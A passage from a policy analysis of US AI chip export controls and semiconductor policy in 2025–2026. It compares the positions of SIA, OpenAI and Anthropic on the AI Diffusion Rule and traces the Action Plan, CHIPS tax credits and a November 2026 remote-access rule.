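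Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed on April 29, "strongly supports" the rule. The company expected extremely powerful AI as early as late 2026 or 2027 and thought the first country to develop it would gain a decisive advantage. It argued that limiting China's supply of advanced chips was the best way to protect the American lead, because more computing power generally produces more capable models.

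Anthropic quoted the founder of China's DeepSeek as saying that the embargo on high-end chips was the company's main constraint. It also cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power used to train leading Chinese models had grown about threefold a year since late 2021, compared with fivefold for American ones. Anthropic attributed the gap to export controls, but the slowdown began almost a year before the controls of October 2022, so they can explain only part of it. The comparison of chips was stronger evidence. Huawei's newest AI chip delivered half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and only about a fifth of the Ascend 910B chips made for Huawei were free of defects.

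If China needed American chips that it could not buy openly, it had good reason to smuggle them. Anthropic's examples of smuggling varied in quality. One involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each, when an H100 cost more than $20,000. Another concerned a woman who hid processors in a fake pregnancy bump, but the article Anthropic cited says they were ordinary Intel computer processors. A case in Singapore was much more relevant, because prosecutors there were investigating an alleged fraud involving $390 million of servers, which Anthropic described as a scheme to supply Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.

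Smuggling through third countries is a strong argument for licensing sales to those countries, because a license application lets officials examine the buyer, but it is a weaker argument for capping sales to legitimate buyers. CSIS described the best argument that caps would reduce smuggling, which is that fewer accelerators outside the favored group would leave less surplus to divert.

Anthropic also supported the caps because, it argued, there were too few chips and too little electrical equipment to build large data centers both in the United States and overseas. Without limits, it said, cheap energy and foreign subsidies would draw construction abroad, and the United States might depend on foreign data centers within three to five years. Anthropic compared this to the country's declining share of chipmaking, which SIA had cited to argue for tax credits. But if chips were as scarce as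 Anthropic said, SIA's members would lose less from blocked sales than they feared, and American AI labs, including Anthropic, would get more chips.

Anthropic opposed any pause while the administration considered changes, because it expected Chinese buyers to stockpile chips in the meantime. It pointed to $16 billion in Chinese orders for the H20 before the government restricted that chip in April. This was good evidence that companies rush to buy before a control takes effect, though the AI Diffusion Rule did not cover the H20.

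### OpenAI's proposed changes

OpenAI took a position between the other two in its March 13 submission to OSTP. Its vice president for global affairs, Lehane (2025), proposed keeping three tiers but moving many more countries to the top one. To qualify, a country would have to commit to using AI in ways that promoted its citizens' freedoms and pose a fairly low risk of diversion. Only countries with a record of letting controlled chips or other American technology reach China or its partners would remain in the middle tier, and they would get help to move up. OpenAI also wanted to end country caps on computing power.

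OpenAI's proposal was much closer to SIA's on sales to friendly countries. OpenAI openly described its approach as commercial and wanted as much of the world as possible to build on American AI. On China, it was closer to Anthropic. It suggested that the government could extend its controls to chips needed to run models at scale and for reinforcement learning, a description that fits the H20, and it wanted allies to ban Huawei chips.

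| Issue | SIA | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Rethink it | Keep three tiers, change who is in them | Keep and strengthen it |
| Middle-tier countries | Use existing country groups, avoid uniform caps | Promote most of them, end country caps | Allow more chips in return for security agreements |
| Small orders | Limit is too low | Keep existing exceptions | Limit is too high |
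| Controls on China | Narrow, and matched by allies | Keep, possibly extend | Extend to the H20 |
| Help at home | Tax credits for chip factories and design | Tax credits, loans and government purchases for AI infrastructure | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 |

All three groups saw problems with how BIS had sorted countries into tiers, since even Anthropic thought some middle-tier countries should be able to earn better access. SIA and Anthropic were also both concerned about BIS's resources. SIA doubted that the agency could administer such a complicated system during federal staff cuts, so it argued for simpler rules, while Anthropic wanted BIS to have a bigger budget.

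### The withdrawal

By May 8, the administration had signaled that it would replace the rule with a simpler framework, but it had reportedly not made a final decision, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

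The announcement left the rule formally in place. BIS said it would rescind it through a later notice in the Federal Register and eventually issue a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains. In the meantime, it told its enforcement officials not to enforce the requirements, including the caps, that exporters would have had to comply with from May 15, two days later.

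## The July 2025 Action Plan and the fate of each request to December 2026

When the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, most of SIA's March requests were still open. Congress settled several tax questions in a law that Trump signed on July 4, and the White House published the Action Plan on July 23. The Plan consists mostly of "recommended policy actions" for federal agencies. It could not change the tax code or provide money, so its value to SIA depended on how the agencies acted on its recommendations.

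### CHIPS Act money

The White House kept the CHIPS Act in the Action Plan, though Trump had told Congress in March to scrap it. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the full text archived by AGORA, directs a "revamped CHIPS Program Office" to remove "all extraneous policy requirements" from the factory projects it funds. SIA had made nearly the same request, asking for fewer conditions "unrelated to U.S. economic and national security". Neither document lists the conditions, but one likely target was the Biden administration's requirement that companies seeking more than $150 million submit a plan for their workers' childcare.

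The White House also wanted "a strong return on investment for the American taxpayer", which SIA had not requested. In August 2025, the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion, using money from awards that Intel had won but not yet received. It also dropped the profit-sharing and repayment terms on $2.2 billion it had paid Intel earlier.

Intel therefore got its money with fewer conditions, but it had to give up shares for what it had expected to receive as grants and other federal awards. SIA had asked Commerce to pay out funds "consistent with final awards", and the deal departed greatly from the terms of Intel's. It also put other SIA members such as AMD and Qualcomm in an awkward position, because they now compete with a company partly owned by the government that licenses their exports.

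SIA's requests on chip research fared worse. It wanted the National Semiconductor Technology Center to continue and open affiliated centers for fields such as memory. The Action Plan mentions chip research programs mainly as a way to bring AI tools into manufacturing. In August 2025, Commerce moved to reclaim up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the nonprofit that ran the center. Commerce kept other research money available but began asking for equity in exchange for that too. In December 2025, it offered up to $150 million for a stake in xLight, a startup developing lasers for chipmaking.

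### A larger tax credit with the same deadline

SIA had asked for a longer and broader Section 48D credit. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Welcomes Legislation to Strengthen U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Credit* (2025), published on May 2, backed a House bill to raise the rate from 25% to 35% and extend the credit for four years. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, signed on July 4, raised the rate to 35% but didn't extend the credit and still excluded chip design. The Action Plan doesn't mention the credit.

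The higher rate raises the break-even construction premium from 33% to about 54% (1/(1 − 0.35) − 1). This exceeds the top of SIA's 25–50% range for the cost gap, though that range also includes operating costs.

The effect is smaller over ten years of operation. For the fab described by Varas and colleagues, the credit is now worth up to $7 billion, which offsets a premium of roughly 21–30%, up from 14–20%. For some fabs, the credit alone could now close the estimated gap of 25–30% with Taiwan or Singapore, but not the gap of about 50% with China.

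It is unclear how much new construction the increase would bring. The 35% rate applies to property that companies put into service from 2026 onward, including fabs they had started years earlier. A company that installed $10 billion of qualifying equipment in 2026 would receive an extra $1 billion even if it had chosen the site in 2023. Companies had less than 18 months from the law's passage to begin construction on new projects. A longer credit at the old rate might have influenced new projects more, because companies spend years choosing sites and obtaining permits.

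SIA did better on its other tax requests. The law permanently restored the immediate deduction of domestic research costs. It also kept most of the tax benefit for foreign income from intellectual property held in the United States. The rate on that income was due to rise from 13.1% to 16.4% in 2026, but Congress set it at about 14% and let more income qualify.

### The campaign for an extension

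SIA addressed the credit's deadline again in May 2026, when it joined 17 other business groups in asking Congress by letter to extend the credit and expand it to cover chip design and research (Semiconductor Industry Association, *Top Business Groups Urge Congress to Extend, Expand Successful Semiconductor Tax Credit*, 2026). The groups represented chipmakers as well as chip customers in AI, cloud computing, defense and medical technology. SEMI, a trade group whose members include suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials, brought company tax executives to Washington to make the case in person.

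Both parties' leaders on the Senate Finance Committee responded in August, promising in the committee's *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit* to work with colleagues in both chambers on an extension. Both had local reasons to care, since Mike Crapo represents Idaho, where Micron has its headquarters, and Ron Wyden represents Oregon, where Intel has its largest operations.

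On November 19, Senators John Cornyn and Mark Kelly introduced S. 5809, a bill to extend the tax credit for five years, according to the Korean news report *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026). SIA called for Congress to pass it before the end of the year. The bill was with the Finance Committee, according to the report, which was published on November 27. Without a new law, projects that begin construction after December 31, 2026 will not qualify, while those already under way will keep the credit. Congress could revive the credit later, but companies cannot safely plan a fab on that assumption.

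The same report put announced private investment at more than $825 billion, up from the $540 billion in SIA's March submission. The credit's effect on this increase is unclear because the government was also using tariffs to press companies to build in the United States. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, argued that tariffs give companies a reason to build and the credit makes the investment affordable. He wanted the credit extended through 2032, a year longer than the Senate bill would provide.

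In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, Michel (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute described the credit as a data center subsidy and recommended letting it expire on schedule. The credit subsidizes factories that make chips and chipmaking equipment, so data centers benefit only indirectly. Strong demand for AI chips does weaken the case for a subsidy, since companies may add capacity without one, but SIA's argument that the credit affects where they add it remains.

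The cost of an extension is also uncertain. In March, SIA cited an official estimate of $8.445 billion over ten years, which assumed a 25% rate. Scaling that to the new rate gives about $11.8 billion, which is probably still far too low because the original estimate left out most of the extension's later cost.

### Buyers at home and abroad

SIA asked for purchasing preferences that would bring customers to American fabs. The Action Plan sets a similar goal, to ensure that "the domestic AI computing stack is built on American products", in a passage on keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of data centers. That sentence doesn't define an American product, so an accelerator designed in California and made in Taiwan might count. If it did, the policy would help Nvidia without bringing any work to a US fab.

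On the day the White House released the Plan, Trump revoked Executive Order 14141, the Biden order that SIA had offered as a model. SIA had wanted to widen the order's requirement for US-made chips, but the revocation ended the requirement.

The Plan was much closer to SIA's position on foreign sales. The White House wanted to export America's "full AI technology stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It warned that countries unable to buy from the United States would turn to US rivals, which was also SIA's main argument against broad export controls.

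Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order the same day the Action Plan was released, and SIA welcomed it. Groups of companies propose complete packages of AI technology, and Commerce selects among them. Agencies such as the Export-Import Bank can then help with financing and negotiations. A package must still meet US security requirements, so the program doesn't replace export licensing.

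The program's value to chip companies depends on which products count as part of the stack. When Commerce asked for advice, SEMI recommended that it include older types of chips and chipmaking technology. SIA had made a similar point in March when it listed the many ordinary chips in an AI server. A narrow definition would mostly help the few companies that sell accelerators, memory and networking equipment for AI.

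### Smaller requests

For several of SIA's other requests, the Action Plan offered either something related or nothing at all.

| SIA's request | Closest provision in the Action Plan |
|---|---|
| More technical training | Apprenticeships and industry-designed courses for AI infrastructure jobs, such as electricians |
| Easier immigration for skilled graduates | None |
| Quicker permits for power lines | Faster environmental permits, mainly for data centers and their power supply, and power line upgrades |
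| Faster chemical reviews and exemptions for essential substances | Lighter regulation under several environmental laws, without naming the chemicals law SIA wanted to reform |
| Several vendors for each AI system | A purchasing "toolbox" that lets agencies choose among AI models |
| Protection for confidential data entered into AI systems | Cooperation with AI developers to protect their own technology |
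| A review of past export controls | None |

The purchasing toolbox would not solve the supply problem SIA described. An agency might choose among five AI models that all run on one company's chips, and a fault or shortage in those chips could affect all five.

On immigration, the administration soon moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on many new petitions for H-1B visas, which chip companies use to hire foreign engineers. The payment raised the cost of hiring some of the workers SIA wanted to attract.

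### Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking

SIA wanted BIS to examine whether its existing export controls worked before adding more. The Action Plan instead has a section on closing "loopholes", which directs Commerce to develop controls on the sub-systems of chipmaking machines because the United States and its allies restricted the major machines but left many of their components uncontrolled. This would expand a set of controls that SIA already considered too broad.

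The case for controlling sub-systems is reasonable, because a Chinese company that cannot buy a complete machine may be able to build one from imported parts. But many sub-systems have several uses and several suppliers, so controls that other countries don't match could simply move sales to foreign competitors.

The White House wanted allies to match American controls, as SIA had recommended. SIA envisioned joint action with other supplier countries, but under the Plan, the government was also to consider penalties if allies replaced the goods that American companies could no longer sell. These penalties were tariffs and the foreign direct product rules, which can restrict items made abroad with US technology. SIA's members would benefit if foreign competitors faced the same limits, but many also depend on allied factories and customers that the penalties could hurt.

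The Action Plan proposed only exploring, with industry, features that verify an AI accelerator's location, so officials could tell if it had reached a prohibited country. Location checks could support SIA's case for easier sales to friendly countries, because a government that can trace chips has less need to cap their sale. But the checks would add costs and technical obligations for chip designers, and would not reveal who was using a chip remotely.

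The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects statements from companies with different hopes for the Plan. The chip designer Arm praised its plans to promote exports of American AI technology, while Anthropic stressed "maintaining strong export controls". Micron welcomed the Plan's attention to US chip manufacturing.

In practice, the administration tightened export controls at some points and loosened them at others. After restricting sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, it agreed that summer to let them resume in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, Trump said Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. These decisions offered access to a market SIA considered essential, but a revenue share has no obvious connection to the "specific national security objectives"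 that SIA wanted every control to serve.

In September 2025, however, BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to businesses at least 50% owned by those companies. SIA responded in October by repeating its March request to avoid "unilateral controls". The administration suspended the rule in November under a trade truce with China, which suggests that diplomacy mattered more than SIA's comments.

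In September 2025, SIA's Neuffer (2025) wrote to congressional leaders with "serious concerns" about the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over customers in China and other restricted countries. Congress left it out of that year's defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reported that Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of bills to restrict advanced chip sales to China on December 3, 2026. Members of his committee wanted to attach them to the next defense bill.

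### Remote access and the November 2026 rule

The Action Plan does not address SIA's March point about remote access. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the legal gap on remote access to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS decided that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules. BIS reaffirmed this view in 2014.

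The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency said the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a company needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

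BIS set the threshold at 12 million TPP. At the conversion rate CSIS used for the AI Diffusion Rule, that equals about 760 Nvidia H100s, less than half of what a buyer could have ordered in a year without a license under that rule. A Malaysian data center renting 700 H100s to a Chinese company would be under the limit, but another 100 would put it over. This would be true even if the extra 100 were in a second facility, as long as the two facilities work as a single linked system, because BIS counts their computing power together.

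The license requirement can also apply after the original sale, for example if a data center starts out serving ordinary customers and later rents enough capacity to a Chinese company. Data centers that already provided this much computing power have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

The rule partly addresses SIA's complaint that chip companies cannot control who uses their products over a network. It makes data center operators responsible for changes they make after buying the chips, and a chipmaker needs a license only if it knows about the intended use at the time of the transaction. But "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly likely, so chipmakers cannot avoid responsibility by not asking. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes BIS as requiring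 "robust due diligence" from chip exporters as well as data centers.

BIS regulated remote access by restricting the supply of chips to data centers, so the new control still depends on hardware. It also now requires a license to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher. Companies with US headquarters can receive chips in these countries without a license if the exporter reports the transaction. Oracle could therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than under the AI Diffusion Rule's 7% limit, while a Malaysian competitor would have to wait for licenses. SIA had objected in April 2025 that the earlier rule favored a few large cloud providers, and this exemption may have a similar effect.

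In the same document, BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on the weights of advanced AI models. This removed the country caps SIA had opposed, and BIS returned to existing country groups for many license requirements, as SIA had asked. But removing the controls on model weights left chips more central to US export policy on AI. SIA had wanted the opposite, complaining that hardware had become the main target.

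BIS also used the rule to narrow the ways some chip factories can overcome the January 2025 presumption that their advanced chips are for AI data centers. This change applies when the chip's designer is not on an approved list. The rule's main changes do not include the controls on chipmaking sub-systems or the location checks that the White House had proposed in the Action Plan.

SIA had asked the government to consult industry before imposing new controls and, where possible, to allow time to adjust. BIS published this rule as an interim final rule, which took effect before the public could comment. Existing data centers received 90 days, and shipments already on the way could qualify for a separate 30-day grace period. Morrison Foerster wrote that some of the changes were unexpected and would have major effects on several industries. Companies and trade groups have until January 19, 2027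 to comment, and the firm singled out the computing threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers as topics for comments.
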